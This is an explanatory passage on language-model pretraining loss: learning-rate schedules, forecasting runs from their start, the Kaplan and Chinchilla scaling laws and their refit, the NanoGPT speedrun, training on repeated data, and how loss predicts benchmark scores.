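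Comparing runs partway through is riskier, because the curves can cross. Suppose two models are trained with equal compute, and one has eight times as many parameters as the other. At any moment the small model has seen eight times as much text. Suppose also that excess loss is the sum of a part that shrinks with the amount of text, as in the table, and a part that depends only on model size, which is the form of some fitted scaling laws. Let the size part be 0.30 for the small model and 0.15 for the large one. When the text part is 0.40 for the small model, it is 0.72 for the large one, so the small model has the lower excess loss, 0.70 against 0.87. After 128 times as much compute, the text parts are 0.10 and 0.18, and the large model has the lower excess loss, 0.33 against 0.40. If the same losses are plotted against tokens instead of compute, the large model is ahead at every point and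 the curves never cross.

### Learning rates

The learning rate sets how far each step moves the parameters. A high rate makes fast progress, but each batch is a noisy sample of the corpus, so the parameters keep jittering around good values. *Straight to Zero* (2025) describes a long phase of training in which this noise is the main obstacle to lowering the loss. Developers therefore lower the rate towards the end of training, which reduces the jitter and the loss.

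*A Multi-Power Law for Loss Curve Prediction Across Learning Rate Schedules* (Luo, Wen and colleagues, 2025) gives a formula for how the learning rate schedule affects the loss curve. The loss at any step is a power law in the sum of all the learning rates so far, minus a correction that grows roughly in proportion to how far the rate has come down. Fitted to at most three runs, the formula could predict the whole loss curve under schedules not used in the fit. The loss halfway through a long run is therefore usually higher than the final loss of a run planned to end at that step. The Kempner Institute's *Anytime Pretraining* uses a fairer reference for one common schedule, a curve that joins the best final losses of separate runs, each with a schedule tuned to its own length.

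Lowering the learning rate changes a model's loss more than it changes its ability. In *Pre-training LLM without Learning Rate Decay Enhances Supervised Fine-Tuning*, Yano, Kiyono and colleagues (2026) trained models of one and eight billion parameters under several learning rate schedules. The figures below are for four of the eight-billion-parameter runs. Each figure is the difference from the best result on that measure under any schedule that lowered the rate.

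| Learning rate after warmup | Validation loss | Benchmark average before fine-tuning | Benchmark average after fine-tuning |
|---|---|---|---|
| Constant to the end | +0.127 | −0.8 | +1.1 |
| Constant, then a short fall to zero | +0.014 | 0.0 | −0.3 |
| Straight-line fall to zero | 0.000 | −1.8 | 0.0 |
| Cosine-shaped fall to zero | +0.008 | −2.3 | −0.1 |

On the invented curve above, a run would have to stop at about a fifth of its steps to end up 0.127 nats worse. Yet the constant-rate model beat the lowest-loss model on both benchmark averages. Yano and colleagues attribute its better result after fine-tuning to its parameters lying in a flatter region, where further training can move them without raising the loss much. The benchmark differences are small, and one or two points could partly be noise, but the one-billion-parameter models showed the same reversal after fine-tuning. A gap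 of 0.1 nats between runs with different schedules is therefore weak evidence about which model is better.

### Smoothing, spikes and shuffling

Each logged value of the training loss comes from one batch, so the raw curve is jagged, and charts usually show a moving average. An average over past steps overstates the current loss while the loss is falling. On the invented curve, averaging over the last 1,000 steps overstates the loss by 0.12 nats at step 2,000 and by less than 0.001 at step 100,000. Smoothing can therefore badly distort comparisons early in training, but late in training it mostly just removes noise.

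Larger disturbances appear in the log of a 32-billion-parameter model from Marin, a project that trains models in the open. For about 70,000 steps, the model's loss kept spiking and recovering. Limiting the size of the updates softened the spikes but didn't stop them, and at step 80,000 they became unmanageable. The team then switched to a design that normalizes some of the values inside the attention layers, and the spikes did not return. The switch itself raised the loss, which took about 10 billion of the run's 6.4 trillion tokens to recover.

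Near step 190,000, the training loss shifted again and stayed shifted, while the validation losses were unaffected. The team had been shuffling the data by stepping through it at a fixed stride, and concluded that batches were now coming from related stretches of text. The shift therefore reflected a change in the training text rather than a sudden change in the model. They went back to step 160,000 and finished the run with a better shuffle and cleaner mathematical data. The resulting model averaged 65.2 on 19 benchmarks, against 63.2 for the equally large OLMo 2 32B, so a run with an irregular loss curve can still produce a good model.

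### Forecasting the end of a run from its start

In 2020, Kaplan and colleagues wrote that training curves follow predictable power laws, so the early part of a curve roughly predicts the rest (quoted in 12 Grams of Carbon, *The Final "Ilya's Papers to Carmack" Paper*). Zhao, Li and colleagues (2026) tested this kind of forecast on 682 real runs in *Reading the Tea Leaves, Again*. A forecaster saw the first 20% of each run and predicted the rest. Its skill score was 0 if it did no better than repeating the last value it had seen, and 1 for a perfect forecast.

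On 150 pretraining runs, the language model Claude Opus 5 scored 0.70 when given each run's settings, description and code as well as its curve. LC-PFN, a small network that extrapolates curves from the numbers alone, scored 0.66, so the shape of the curve contained most of the information needed to extrapolate it. On a mixed subset of runs, the strongest language models scored 0.51 to 0.54 when given only a tenth of each run, and 0.61 to 0.62 when given a fifth. Every method did worse with sparse logs. On runs that individuals had uploaded to the Hugging Face website, which also included fine-tuning and reinforcement learning, Claude Opus 5 scored 0.31 and LC-PFN 0.07.

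The early part of a run's loss curve can't show the effect of a change made later in training. Zhao and colleagues trained 72 small runs, some with a longer final cooldown of the learning rate or with part of the model frozen partway through. Both changes took effect after the 20% mark. The run that was ahead at 20% had the lower final loss in only 46% of pairs that differed in the freezing and 45% of pairs that differed in the cooldown. Two language models that read a description of the freezing correctly picked the run with the lower final loss in all 36 pairs. One of them, GPT-5.6 Sol, predicted that freezing would raise the loss by 0.098 nats, and the measured increase was 0.116. Failures were harder to predict. With one false alarm allowed per five healthy runs, the best general-purpose monitor caught 41% of the failing runs.

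These forecasts can still save compute. Zhao and colleagues took sets of pretraining runs that other groups had already completed and simulated stopping all but one run in each set after 20% of training, using GPT-5.6 Sol's forecasts to choose which run to continue. On average, the gap between that run's final loss and the best in its set was at most 1% of the set's range of final losses. Choosing runs by their current loss instead would have required continuing a quarter or half of them to do as well.

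Benchmark scores are harder to forecast from the loss. The usual method fits an S-shaped curve from average loss to the score on each benchmark. *Neural Neural Scaling Laws* (Hu, Pan and colleagues, 2026) tested this method with the true future loss, and it still missed scores on 66 tasks by an average of 3.56 percentage points. The paper's own network used only the first 20% of each run and missed by 1.99. Part of its advantage came from the run's early benchmark scores, which the usual method ignores, but the probabilities the language model gave to 256,000 individual tokens also helped. On all ten benchmarks with separately listed results, this network beat a version that used only the early scores. A third version, which used the early scores and the average probability, did worse than the scores-only version on eight of the ten.

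## How loss changes with model size and training data

A single run's loss curve shows how one model improves as it trains on more text. To find out how final loss depends on model size and the amount of training text, researchers train many models, varying both, and fit a formula called a scaling law to the results. The two best-known laws, from 2020 and 2022, implied conflicting ways to divide compute between model size and training text, and nobody had a tested explanation for the conflict until 2024.

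### The 2020 law

Kaplan, McCandlish and colleagues (2020), in *Scaling Laws for Neural Language Models*, trained transformers, the standard design for language models, with between 768 and 1.5 billion parameters. The training sets held between 22 million and 23 billion tokens of web text. When a model had plenty of text, its loss followed

L = (8.8 × 10¹³ / N)^0.076

where N is the number of parameters. Doubling N lowers the loss by about 5%. Similar power laws held for the amount of data, with an exponent of 0.095, and for compute, with 0.050. The shape of the model hardly mattered. They could change the ratio of its width to its depth by a factor of 40 with only a slight effect on loss. They also warned that constants such as 8.8 × 10¹³ depend on the tokenizer and have no deeper meaning.

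Training compute is roughly 6 × N × D, where N is the number of parameters and D is the number of training tokens, so a fixed amount of compute can go toward a larger model or more text. Kaplan and colleagues found that larger models needed fewer tokens to reach a given loss, and concluded that most of any increase in compute should go into model size. They estimated that the best model size grows as compute to the power 0.73 and the number of tokens as compute to the power 0.27, so with ten times the compute, the best model would be more than five times larger but trained on less than twice as much text. Developers followed this approach, training GPT-3, with 175 billion parameters, and Gopher, with 280 billion, on about 300 billion tokens each.

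### Chinchilla

In *Training Compute-Optimal Large Language Models* (2022), Hoffmann, Borgeaud and colleagues at DeepMind trained more than 400 models of 70 million to 16 billion parameters on 5 to 500 billion tokens. In one part of the study, they fixed a compute budget and trained models of many sizes, each on as many tokens as the budget allowed. The smallest models lacked capacity and the largest were trained on too little text, so loss was lowest at an intermediate size. Across nine budgets, that size grew as compute to the power 0.49. Two other methods gave exponents of 0.50 and 0.46. These estimates imply that model size and training text should grow at about the same rate as compute increases.

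To test whether a smaller model trained on more text would perform better for the same compute, DeepMind trained Chinchilla with roughly the compute used for Gopher. Chinchilla has 70 billion parameters, a quarter of Gopher's size, and was trained on 1.4 trillion tokens, or 20 per parameter. Its perplexity on a set of Wikipedia articles was 7.16 against Gopher's 7.75, a gap of 0.08 nats per token, and it scored 67.6% against 60.0% on MMLU, a collection of exam questions. Chinchilla also had a different optimizer (the procedure that adjusts the parameters) and a slightly different tokenizer and mix of data. With four times as much training text, its data was also more likely to include some of the test articles. Still, Chinchilla beat Gopher on nearly every task tested.

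### Why the laws disagreed

Hoffmann and colleagues attributed the difference between their results and those of Kaplan and colleagues to the learning rate schedule. Kaplan and colleagues had used one long schedule for every run and measured losses partway through, before the learning rate had come down. Those losses were higher than they would have been with a schedule matched to the shorter run, which made short training look worse than it was.

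Porian, Wortsman and colleagues (2024), in *Resolving Discrepancies in Compute-Optimal Scaling of Language Models*, tested that explanation with over 900 runs on models of 5 to 901 million parameters. They first reproduced the 2020 result and then changed the setup step by step. The table gives the exponent of the best model size on two corpora. (It starts above 0.73 because Kaplan and colleagues reached that figure after a correction for batch size.)

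| Setup | OpenWebText2 | RefinedWeb |
|---|---|---|
| As in 2020 | 0.86 | 0.84 |
| Count the compute of the model's last layer | 0.70 | 0.71 |
| Also shorten the warmup | 0.60 | 0.60 |
| Also lower the learning rate to suit each budget | 0.57 | 0.57 |
| Instead, tune the optimizer for each model size, with a constant rate | 0.52 | 0.50 |

Kaplan and colleagues' compute count omitted the last layer, which turns the model's internal state into a score for each token in the vocabulary. This understated compute by about 10% for the larger models and about 90% for the smallest. Their learning-rate warmup lasted 1.57 billion tokens, so small models could use up a small training budget before the learning rate reached its full value. They also used one large batch size for all models, which gave small models only a few hundred steps. All of this made small models look worse than they needed to at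 small budgets, so the best model size seemed to grow steeply with budget.

Matching the learning rate schedule to the training budget lowered the loss substantially but barely changed the best model size. Hoffmann and colleagues were therefore right that the schedule distorts loss figures, but they seem to have been wrong that it explained the disagreement over model size.

Pearce and Song (2024), in *Reconciling Kaplan and Chinchilla Scaling Laws*, reached a similar answer by simulation. They applied the Chinchilla formula to model sizes in the 2020 range, left out the embedding parameters, which represent the tokens, and got an exponent of 0.74 to 0.78. They then trained five tiny models and got 0.49 when they counted all parameters and 0.74 when they left out the embeddings. *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) still gives a version of the older explanation, tracing the error to the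 use of early, unconverged training. That is partly right because of the warmup problem, but miscounted compute mattered at least as much.

### The formula and its refit

Hoffmann and colleagues' third method was to fit a single formula to all their runs:

L(N, D) = 1.69 + 406.4/N^0.339 + 410.7/D^0.285

The formula predicts loss as the sum of three terms. The first is a constant, about 1.69, which is the estimated loss with unlimited parameters and text. The second is the loss added by the model's finite size, and the third is the loss added by finite training data. With 1.4 trillion training tokens, the data term is 0.142. The size term is 0.085 for a model with 70 billion parameters and 0.186 for one with 7 billion, so their predicted losses are 1.92 and 2.02.

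The constants that Hoffmann's team published were slightly wrong. Besiroglu, Erdil and colleagues (2024) did not have the original data, so in *Chinchilla Scaling* they recovered 240 runs from a published chart, estimating each run's loss from the color of its point, to within about 0.01. The published formula fitted these points badly, partly because Hoffmann's team had rounded the data exponent from 0.2849 to 0.28, which inflates the data term by about 13% at 100 billion tokens. Their fitting program had also stopped too early, as they confirmed. The range they gave for the size exponent, 0.454 to 0.455, was a sign of error, because such precision would have required about 600,000 runs.

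| | Hoffmann and colleagues | Besiroglu and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| Floor | 1.6934 | 1.8172 |
| Size term | 406.4/N^0.3392 | 482.01/N^0.3478 |
| Data term | 410.7/D^0.2849 | 2085.43/D^0.3658 |
| Loss at 70 billion parameters, 1.4 trillion tokens | 1.92 | 1.97 |
| Loss at 7 billion parameters, 1.4 trillion tokens | 2.02 | 2.07 |

The original and refitted constants both put the gap between the two models at 0.10 nats, but they give different estimates of how far the models are from the irreducible loss and how much more data would help. Besiroglu and colleagues calculate that the original constants imply an optimum of about 70 tokens per parameter at Chinchilla's scale, which contradicts Chinchilla's design. The refitted constants imply about 20, in line with the other two methods.

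The floor is the least certain of these numbers. Li, Kudugunta and Zettlemoyer (2025), in *(Mis)Fitting Scaling Laws*, point out that the choice of equation, training setup and fitting method can each change a study's conclusions, and here changing only the fitting method moved the floor by 0.12 nats. The formula also extrapolates far beyond the valley experiments. Chinchilla used about 200 times their largest budget, and Hoffmann and colleagues had only two comparable runs at that size.

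### One loss, several models

The formula adds a term for model size and a term for training data, so different combinations of the two can give the same loss. The refit gives a loss of 2.00 for both a 280-billion-parameter model trained on 300 billion tokens and a 20-billion-parameter model trained on 3.1 trillion tokens. The smaller model takes about a quarter less compute to train.

More training data can make up for a smaller model only up to a point. The original constants imply that a 7-billion-parameter model could match Chinchilla's loss if it trained on roughly 100 trillion tokens. The refitted constants imply that it never could, because the loss floor and the model-size term add up to 2.00, which is above Chinchilla's loss even without the term for finite data.

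Developers often train small models for much longer than the formula recommends. *Agentic Large Language Models* lists Llama 3 8B at about 1,875 tokens per parameter, against about 1.7 for GPT-3, and stresses that the 20-to-1 ratio is best only for minimizing loss with a fixed amount of training compute. If the refit applies to Llama's data, the 8B model's loss is about 0.05 nats higher than an 80-billion-parameter model could have reached with the same compute, but the 8B model is a tenth of the size and far cheaper to run.

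### Reading a loss gap as compute

A gap of 0.02 nats means little until someone says how hard it would be to close. The formula gives one way to do that. When a developer divides compute between size and text in the best way, N grows as C^(β/(α+β)), where α and β are the exponents of the size and data terms. The size term shrinks as N^−α, and the data term keeps pace with it, so

excess loss ∝ C^−γ, where γ = αβ/(α+β)

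For the refitted constants γ is 0.178, the figure that Pearce and Song also use. Turning this around, the compute needed to get from one excess loss to a lower one grows by a factor of

(old excess ÷ new excess)^(1/γ)

Chinchilla's predicted loss of 1.97 is 0.157 nats above the refitted floor. Lowering the loss by 0.02 nats would reduce this excess to 0.137. The ratio of the two excesses is 1.146, and raising it to the power 5.6 gives about 2.2, so reaching the lower loss with the same methods would take about 2.2 times the compute. This multiple depends a good deal on the formula, as the next table shows. Each row starts from the loss that its formula predicts for Chinchilla's compute.

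| Formula | Starting loss | Extra compute for 0.02 nats | Extra compute for 0.05 nats |
|---|---|---|---|
| Besiroglu and colleagues | 1.97 | 2.2× | 8.6× |
| Hoffmann and colleagues | 1.92 | 1.8× | 5.1× |
| Kaplan and colleagues (no floor) | 1.71 | 1.3× | 1.8× |

The losses in the bottom row come from a different corpus and tokenizer. The formula without a floor underestimates the compute needed to lower loss, because it allows loss to approach zero. The refit includes a floor, but the estimate of that floor has a standard error of 0.03 nats. If the true floor were 0.03 nats higher and the exponent the same, closing a gap of 0.05 nats would take about 17 times the compute instead of 8.6 times.

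Despite that uncertainty, compute is a better unit than nats for comparing models, because the compute needed to lower loss by a given amount changes so much with scale. In the refit, lowering loss by 0.02 nats takes about 17% more compute at a budget of 10²⁰ operations and 115% more at Chinchilla's budget. Anyone who compares raw loss gaps across models of different scale will therefore underrate progress among the largest ones.

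Converting a drop in loss into an equivalent increase in compute gives an estimate of how much compute the old recipe would need to reach the lower loss. A developer may have reached that loss with a better optimizer or architecture and no extra compute.

### The NanoGPT speedrun

The NanoGPT speedrun is a public contest to train a language model as fast as possible on eight Nvidia H100 chips. Training must reach a validation loss of 3.28 or lower on FineWeb, a corpus of web text. The contest started from Andrej Karpathy's reproduction of the smallest GPT-2 model, which has 124 million parameters and took 45 minutes to train. Contestants may not change the training or validation token streams, according to Ecosyste.ms' *Modded-NanoGPT*, a copy of the project's page. Because the loss varies between runs, they must also submit enough runs to show at p < 0.01 that the average loss meets the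 target.

Every entry in the contest uses the same test text, tokenizer and prediction objective, but context length can vary. The rules allow any length as long as the model assigns a valid probability to the same 10,485,760 tokens, so using more context counts as a legitimate improvement. In January 2025 one contestant reached the target in 2.77 minutes, faster than the record at the time, using a tokenizer with a vocabulary nearly half the size of the required one. Because of that tokenizer, the project's page lists the run as notable but outside the rules.

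By early 2025 the record training time was about 3 minutes, and the winning run needed 0.73 billion tokens, compared with 10 billion for the original. METR (2026), an organization that evaluates AI systems, counted 77 records by 36 contributors up to March 2026, when the record was 1.43 minutes, 31 times faster than at the start. In May, *modded nanoGPT WR* (2026) reported 81.2 seconds. The next month, an automated research system built by Recursive cut the record from 79.7 to 77.5 seconds, according to BestHub's *Recursive AI’s First Results*.

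Training time on fixed hardware doesn't exactly track compute, since a program can also run faster by using the chips better. The LessWrong analysis *measuring the dark energy of ai progress* estimated the number of operations behind each record and found that better use of the chips accounted for a factor of only about 1.1. Nearly all the rest came from a fall in the compute needed to reach the same loss. The analysis estimates a gain of about 1.6 times a year since the original GPT-2 of 2019, for models of this size and with data held constant.

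A variant of the contest counts training steps instead of seconds. Prime Intellect's *Autonomous AI research for nanogpt speedrun* (2026) let AI agents change only the optimizer, the schedules, the starting parameters and some settings. In the larger set of runs in Prime Intellect's *NanoGPT Speedrun Frontier*, the baseline took 3,290 steps, the best human entry took 2,600, and the best AI agent, Claude Fable 5, took 2,726.

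How much of this carries over to large models is uncertain. Contestants have tuned against one validation set for two years, and some tricks may work only at 124 million parameters. The evidence for transfer is decent but partial. The October 2024 recipe, scaled up to 1.5 billion parameters, matched the largest GPT-2 on HellaSwag, a test of choosing sensible endings to passages. Training cost $233, compared with $576 for Karpathy's recipe. METR also notes that Muon, an optimizer developed in the contest, was used to train the large models GLM-4.5 and Kimi K2.

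On a different small-model benchmark, Recursive's *First Steps Toward Automated AI Research* measured a validation loss 0.0263 bits per byte below the previous best, and also expresses the gain as reaching the same loss 1.3 times faster. At four bytes per token, the gap is about 0.07 nats per token. By the refitted formula, the same gap at Chinchilla's scale would correspond to roughly 30 times the compute.

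### When the data repeat

Everything so far assumes that the model trains on each piece of text about once, which is why Hoffmann and colleagues could use training loss in place of test loss. When text repeats, memorization can keep lowering training loss while test loss stalls or rises.

Larger models overfit sooner because they have more room to memorize. Kaplan and colleagues found that the overfitting penalty depends on N^0.74/D, where N is the number of parameters and D is the number of training tokens, so a model eight times larger needs about five times as much text to avoid it. Training well on repeated data has become more important as developers run short of good new text. In the *NanoGPT Slowrun* contest, contestants get 100 million tokens of FineWeb and unlimited compute, and the lowest validation loss wins.

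*Scaling Repeated-Data Pretraining* (Min, October 2026) examined the same situation more systematically. Min trained models of 153 million, 474 million and 1.5 billion parameters repeatedly on a fixed pool of web text, usually 1 billion tokens, and measured validation loss on a separate 100 million tokens. For each model and batch size (the number of 4,096-token sequences processed before each parameter update), Min tuned the learning rate, the number of passes over the data, and the weight decay, which steadily pulls the parameters towards zero and discourages memorization.

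| Model | Best validation loss, batch of 512 | Best validation loss, batch of 64 |
|---|---|---|
| 153 million parameters | 3.416 | 3.332 |
| 474 million parameters | 3.136 | 3.093 |
| 1.5 billion parameters | 3.124 | 2.977 |

All three models did best with batches of 64 and worse with larger or smaller ones. Public training recipes for models of this size use 512 to 2,048. Min's likely explanation is that small batches make the adjustments noisier, which makes it harder for the models to memorize. Batch size also affects comparisons between models. The 1.5-billion-parameter model beats one a third of its size by 0.116 nats with batches of 64 but by only 0.012 with batches of 512, which could wrongly suggest that size had stopped helping.

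Training loss ranked the batch sizes incorrectly. Late in training, the 1.5-billion-parameter model had a lower training loss with batches of 512 than with batches of 64, but a higher validation loss. Batches of 16 also ended with a lower training loss and a higher validation loss than batches of 64.

Small changes to how the training text was repeated also lowered the loss. With batches of 512 and the sequences in the same order on every pass, the best validation loss was 3.205, after 8 passes. Shuffling the sequences lowered it to 3.124, and cutting the documents into new sequences on each pass lowered it to 3.064, after 24 passes. Min then used a single embedding table for both input and output tokens and applied weight decay to it. With these changes and batches of 64, the loss reached 2.946 after 32 passes.

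A loss gap of this kind can't be converted into an amount of extra compute. The model trained with batches of 512 and shuffled sequences reached its best loss after 8 passes and then got worse, so training longer could not have closed the gap. More hardware didn't reliably help either. Given time for 32,000 steps, the 1.5-billion-parameter model reached a lower loss on 16 chips with a small batch than on 64 chips with a large one. The best loss did improve as the pool of unique text grew from 0.333 billion to 3 billion tokens.

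Min's extrapolation to a 70-billion-parameter model with 10 trillion unique tokens gives about 214 passes over the data, which would take 22.6 years on 6,144 chips. Min offers this only as an illustration, because the models measured had at most 1.5 billion parameters. They were also all dense, meaning they use every parameter for every token. Min expects mixture-of-experts models, which use only some of their parameters for each token, to behave differently.

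## Experiments linking lower loss to higher benchmark scores

A scaling law can forecast a model's loss before training. Developers mostly want to know what the model will be able to do, so the forecast's usefulness depends on how well loss predicts benchmark scores. Researchers measure this by training sets of models on the same text with the same tokenizer and plotting each model's scores against its loss. Within such a set, the average score over many benchmarks follows loss closely. Scores on single benchmarks are harder to predict, and research groups disagree about whether to use predicted loss to forecast scores at all.

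### Different sizes, one curve

Du and colleagues tested whether a model's size still matters once its loss is known. They trained models of 1.5, 6 and 32 billion parameters on a mixture of English and Chinese text and saved a copy of each about every 43 billion tokens. Each copy was evaluated on twelve benchmarks, six in each language, covering trivia, reading comprehension, common sense, pronoun resolution, exam questions and math word problems. They plotted the scores against training loss, which should be close to held-out loss because 93.4% of the documents appeared only once.

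The points from all three models fell on the same curve. At a loss of around 2.0, for example, the models' scores on TriviaQA, a set of trivia questions, were indistinguishable. The rank correlation between loss and score was −0.996 on both TriviaQA and HellaSwag, where −1 would mean that score always rose as loss fell.

Copies saved from one run aren't independent, though, and almost anything that changes steadily during training would correlate with scores. Du and colleagues' second experiment is better evidence, because it used 28 separate models of 300 million to 6 billion parameters, each trained from scratch on 33 to 500 billion tokens. Plotted against loss, these models' scores also largely fell on one curve. When the researchers plotted the scores of the three larger models against compute instead, the sizes separated on most tasks, so loss carried information about scores that compute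 did not.

Du and colleagues found the same pattern in two model families trained by other groups, Pythia and Meta's LLaMA, though for LLaMA they had to read the losses and scores off published charts. The exception was the largest LLaMA model, with 65 billion parameters, which scored worse than smaller models at the same loss while its loss was above 1.8. These points cover only the first 10% of its training tokens, and they suggest that Meta smoothed the curves, which distorts early points most. The gap could also be real, because a large model reaches a given loss after reading much less text than a small one and so may have seen fewer of the facts that the tests cover. However, their own 32-billion-parameter model showed no such gap.

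Qin, Hamidieh and Alvarez-Melis (2026), in *Bridging Compute- and Data-Optimal Pretraining*, extended the test to models trained on their data in different ways. They used models of 14 to 600 million parameters and 30 million to 30 billion tokens of fresh text. Some runs used the text once, some repeated it up to 64 times, and some added paraphrases written by a small language model. They measured held-out loss in bits per byte on 5 million documents. When they plotted average accuracy on five benchmarks against that loss, the repeated and paraphrased runs lay on the same curve.

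Models this small score near chance on harder benchmarks such as GSM8K, a set of mathematics word problems. For those, Qin and colleagues measured how well the models predicted the text of the correct answer, and again found a single curve. This is weaker evidence, because predicting answers is itself text prediction. The accuracy result is more informative, but it is an average over five tests, and the largest model is about fifty times smaller than Du and colleagues' largest. All the runs also used one corpus, which may be why the result differs from that of Ni and colleagues, who varied text quality and found that the run with the lowest validation loss didn't have the best scores.

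### Abilities that appear below a loss threshold

In Du and colleagues' experiments, scores on eight of the twelve tests rose from the start as loss fell. On the other four (MMLU, its Chinese counterpart C-Eval, GSM8K and a Chinese translation of GSM8K), all three models scored at chance until their loss fell to about 2.2, and then improved steadily. Loss and scores were less strongly correlated on these four tests (−0.80 for MMLU) because scores stayed flat for a long time while loss fell.

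Du and colleagues write the score above chance as

score = f(L) if L < η, and 0 otherwise

where L is the loss, η is the threshold and f rises as L falls. They call an ability emergent if models with higher loss lack it and models with lower loss have it. This differs from the older definition, which used model size, and it explains why an ability can appear in models of very different sizes. The table shows what it takes to reach a loss of 2.2 according to the refitted Chinchilla formula. Du and colleagues used another corpus, so the figures are only an illustration.

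| Parameters | Training tokens needed | Compute needed |
|---|---|---|
| 1.5 billion | 1.5 trillion | 1.4 × 10²² |
| 6 billion | 110 billion | 3.9 × 10²¹ |
| 32 billion | 40 billion | 7.7 × 10²¹ |

The ability appears at a single loss value but would appear at three different amounts of compute.

In the table, all 28 smaller models also stayed near chance on the four hard tests, so a developer who had only those models could not have forecast the threshold or the slope beyond it. Du and colleagues add that nothing guarantees further thresholds at lower losses. The 2.2 threshold applies only to their tokenizer and text.

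The threshold probably depends more on a test's difficulty than on its question type. RACE, a reading test, uses multiple-choice questions with worked examples in the prompt, as MMLU does, yet RACE scores improved from the beginning. RACE gives the model an article containing the answer, while MMLU requires the model to know the answer already. Changing the scoring metric did not remove the jump on the two exam tests.

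### Forecasting an average

To forecast scores, Gadre, Smyrnis and colleagues (2025), in *Language Models Scale Reliably with Over-Training and on Downstream Tasks*, averaged over many tasks. They trained 104 models of 11 million to 6.9 billion parameters on three collections of web text, and measured every model's held-out loss on the same text. Then they fitted a curve to the average error rate, the share of questions a model gets wrong, on 17 benchmarks:

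error = ε − k × e^(−γL)

Here ε, k and γ are constants. At high loss the last term is close to zero, so the error is close to ε. As the loss falls, the error falls faster and faster. If ε and k are both 1 and γ is the number of tokens in the answer, the formula gives the error rate implied by the earlier formula for answers in which every token must be right. Gadre and colleagues fit all three constants to the data because an average over 17 tasks mixes answers of many lengths and kinds.

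They fitted the curve to six models, the largest with 1.4 billion parameters, and combined it with a scaling law for loss to predict the average error of a 6.9-billion-parameter model. Training that model took over 20 times the compute of all six together. The prediction was off by 0.05% of the true error rate. For a 1.4-billion-parameter model trained on 900 billion tokens, it was off by 3.6%.

Forecasts for single benchmarks were much less accurate. The table shows the gap between the predicted and actual error rates of a 6.9-billion-parameter model, as a percentage of the actual rate.

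| Training text | ARC-Easy | LAMBADA | OpenBookQA | HellaSwag | Average of 17 tasks |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| C4 | 29.0% | 15.0% | 16.8% | 79.6% | 0.14% |
| RedPajama | 5.2% | 14.4% | 8.4% | 25.7% | 0.05% |
| RefinedWeb | 26.1% | 16.6% | 1.9% | 82.0% | 2.94% |

ARC-Easy and OpenBookQA consist of school-level science questions. An error of 80% on HellaSwag means that if the model got 30% of the questions wrong, the forecast was 6% or 54%.

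Average scores are easier to predict than single-task scores because the tasks' deviations partly cancel. Suppose each task's score lands about 4 points from its own curve, in a random direction. The average of 17 tasks would land only about 1 point away, since the average of independent deviations shrinks with the square root of the number of tasks. Averaging doesn't reduce deviations that all the tasks share, such as those from a wrong forecast of the loss.

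The choice of tasks also helped. Gadre and colleagues started with 46 and kept those on which at least one 154-million-parameter model scored at least 10 points above chance. That rule removes most tasks where scores stay near chance until loss falls below a threshold, although they report that adding tasks such as MMLU didn't invalidate the result. The 0.05% error on RedPajama was probably partly luck, because the same method missed by 2.94% on RefinedWeb. It also depended on fitting to a 1.4-billion-parameter model, which takes a lot of compute to train. Leaving that model out raised the error to 10.64%, even though the loss forecast had worked well without it.

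### Two-step prediction

A developer who cares about one benchmark can't rely on errors cancelling out across benchmarks. The usual method is two-step prediction. The first step forecasts the large model's loss from its compute, or from its size and number of training tokens, and the second converts that loss into a benchmark score. Both steps use curves fitted to small models.

Predicting loss from compute, and then score from loss, makes more data usable than predicting score directly from compute. A curve from compute to score can use only finished runs, because a half-finished run has a higher loss than a run planned for that much compute. A curve from loss to score can also use copies saved partway through training, because models with the same loss tend to score alike however they reached it.

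Chen, Huang and colleagues (2025), in *Scaling Laws for Predicting Downstream Performance in LLMs*, used this method with 12 models of 43 million to 3 billion parameters. (This is a different team from the one that defined the coverage profile.) On most of their benchmarks, scores stayed at chance until a model had used about 5 × 10²⁰ operations, which left three finished models for fitting a curve from compute to score. Saved copies gave them many more points. They kept only copies at least 5 points above chance and fitted a straight line:

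score = w₀ + w₁ × L

The line accounted for 93% of the variation in scores on average, and an S-shaped curve predicted less well in their early tests. They then forecast the scores of models with 7 and 13 billion parameters, which used about 5 and 10 times the compute of their largest small model. On six benchmarks, including HellaSwag, TriviaQA and the programming test HumanEval, every forecast was within 5% of the actual score for the 7-billion-parameter model and within 10% for the 13-billion-parameter model. One reason for the difference may be that both models trained on the same 1.26 trillion tokens, so the larger had about half as many tokens per parameter as the models used to forecast loss.

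On MMLU, even the 3-billion-parameter model scored at chance, so the small models' scores couldn't be used to forecast those of larger models. Chen and colleagues instead used saved copies of the 7-billion-parameter model, and forecast the 13-billion-parameter model's score to within 3.54%. Forecasting is also harder when scores rise rapidly with model size. In an experiment that mixed web text with code, forecasts for TriviaQA were off by 20 to 30% because scores jumped from below 12 to above 28 between 1 and 3 billion parameters, and Chen and colleagues had no models in that range.

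In *Establishing Task Scaling Laws via Compute-Efficient Model Ladders*, Bhagia, Liu and colleagues (2024) used 16 small models to forecast the benchmark scores of OLMo 2 models with 7 and 13 billion parameters. They trained small models of four sizes, from 190 million to 1.3 billion parameters, for four durations each. Together, the small models used less than 1% of the compute of the target models.

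Instead of using the loss on general text, they mainly used a "task loss", the loss on the text of a benchmark's correct answers, in bits per byte. For MMLU their fitted formulas, with rounded constants, are

task loss = 0.45 + 38.07/N^0.23 + 100.09/D^0.24

accuracy = 1 − 0.74 ÷ (1 + e^(−4.83 × (task loss − 0.62)))

where N is the number of parameters and D the number of training tokens. The first formula has the same form as the Chinchilla law. The second is an S-shaped curve that starts at 26%, close to the 25% that guessing gives on four options, and rises as the loss falls. For the 7-billion-parameter target, with 3.95 trillion tokens, the three parts of the first formula are about 0.45, 0.21 and 0.09, which makes a task loss of 0.75. The second formula turns that into an accuracy of about 52%. The model actually scored about 49%, and with the unrounded constants the forecast missed by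 only 0.6 points.

The table gives the error of each forecast in percentage points. The columns marked "web loss" give the errors when Bhagia and colleagues used ordinary held-out loss on web text instead of the task loss.

| Benchmark | Questions | 7B, task loss | 7B, web loss | 13B, task loss | 13B, web loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MMLU | 14,042 | 0.6 | 1.1 | 0.3 | 2.6 |
| HellaSwag | 10,042 | 1.2 | 3.7 | 2.1 | 4.7 |
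| ARC-Easy | 2,376 | 8.0 | 1.0 | 9.9 | 1.7 |
| Social IQa | 1,954 | 1.2 | 3.7 | 1.6 | 4.7 |
| PIQA | 1,838 | 0.8 | 0.6 | 0.9 | 1.2 |
| CommonsenseQA | 1,221 | 3.1 | 4.2 | 3.5 | 5.2 |
| ARC-Challenge | 1,172 | 10.4 | 0.9 | 11.1 | 2.5 |
| OpenBookQA | 500 | 5.2 | 1.0 | 3.8 | 5.1 |
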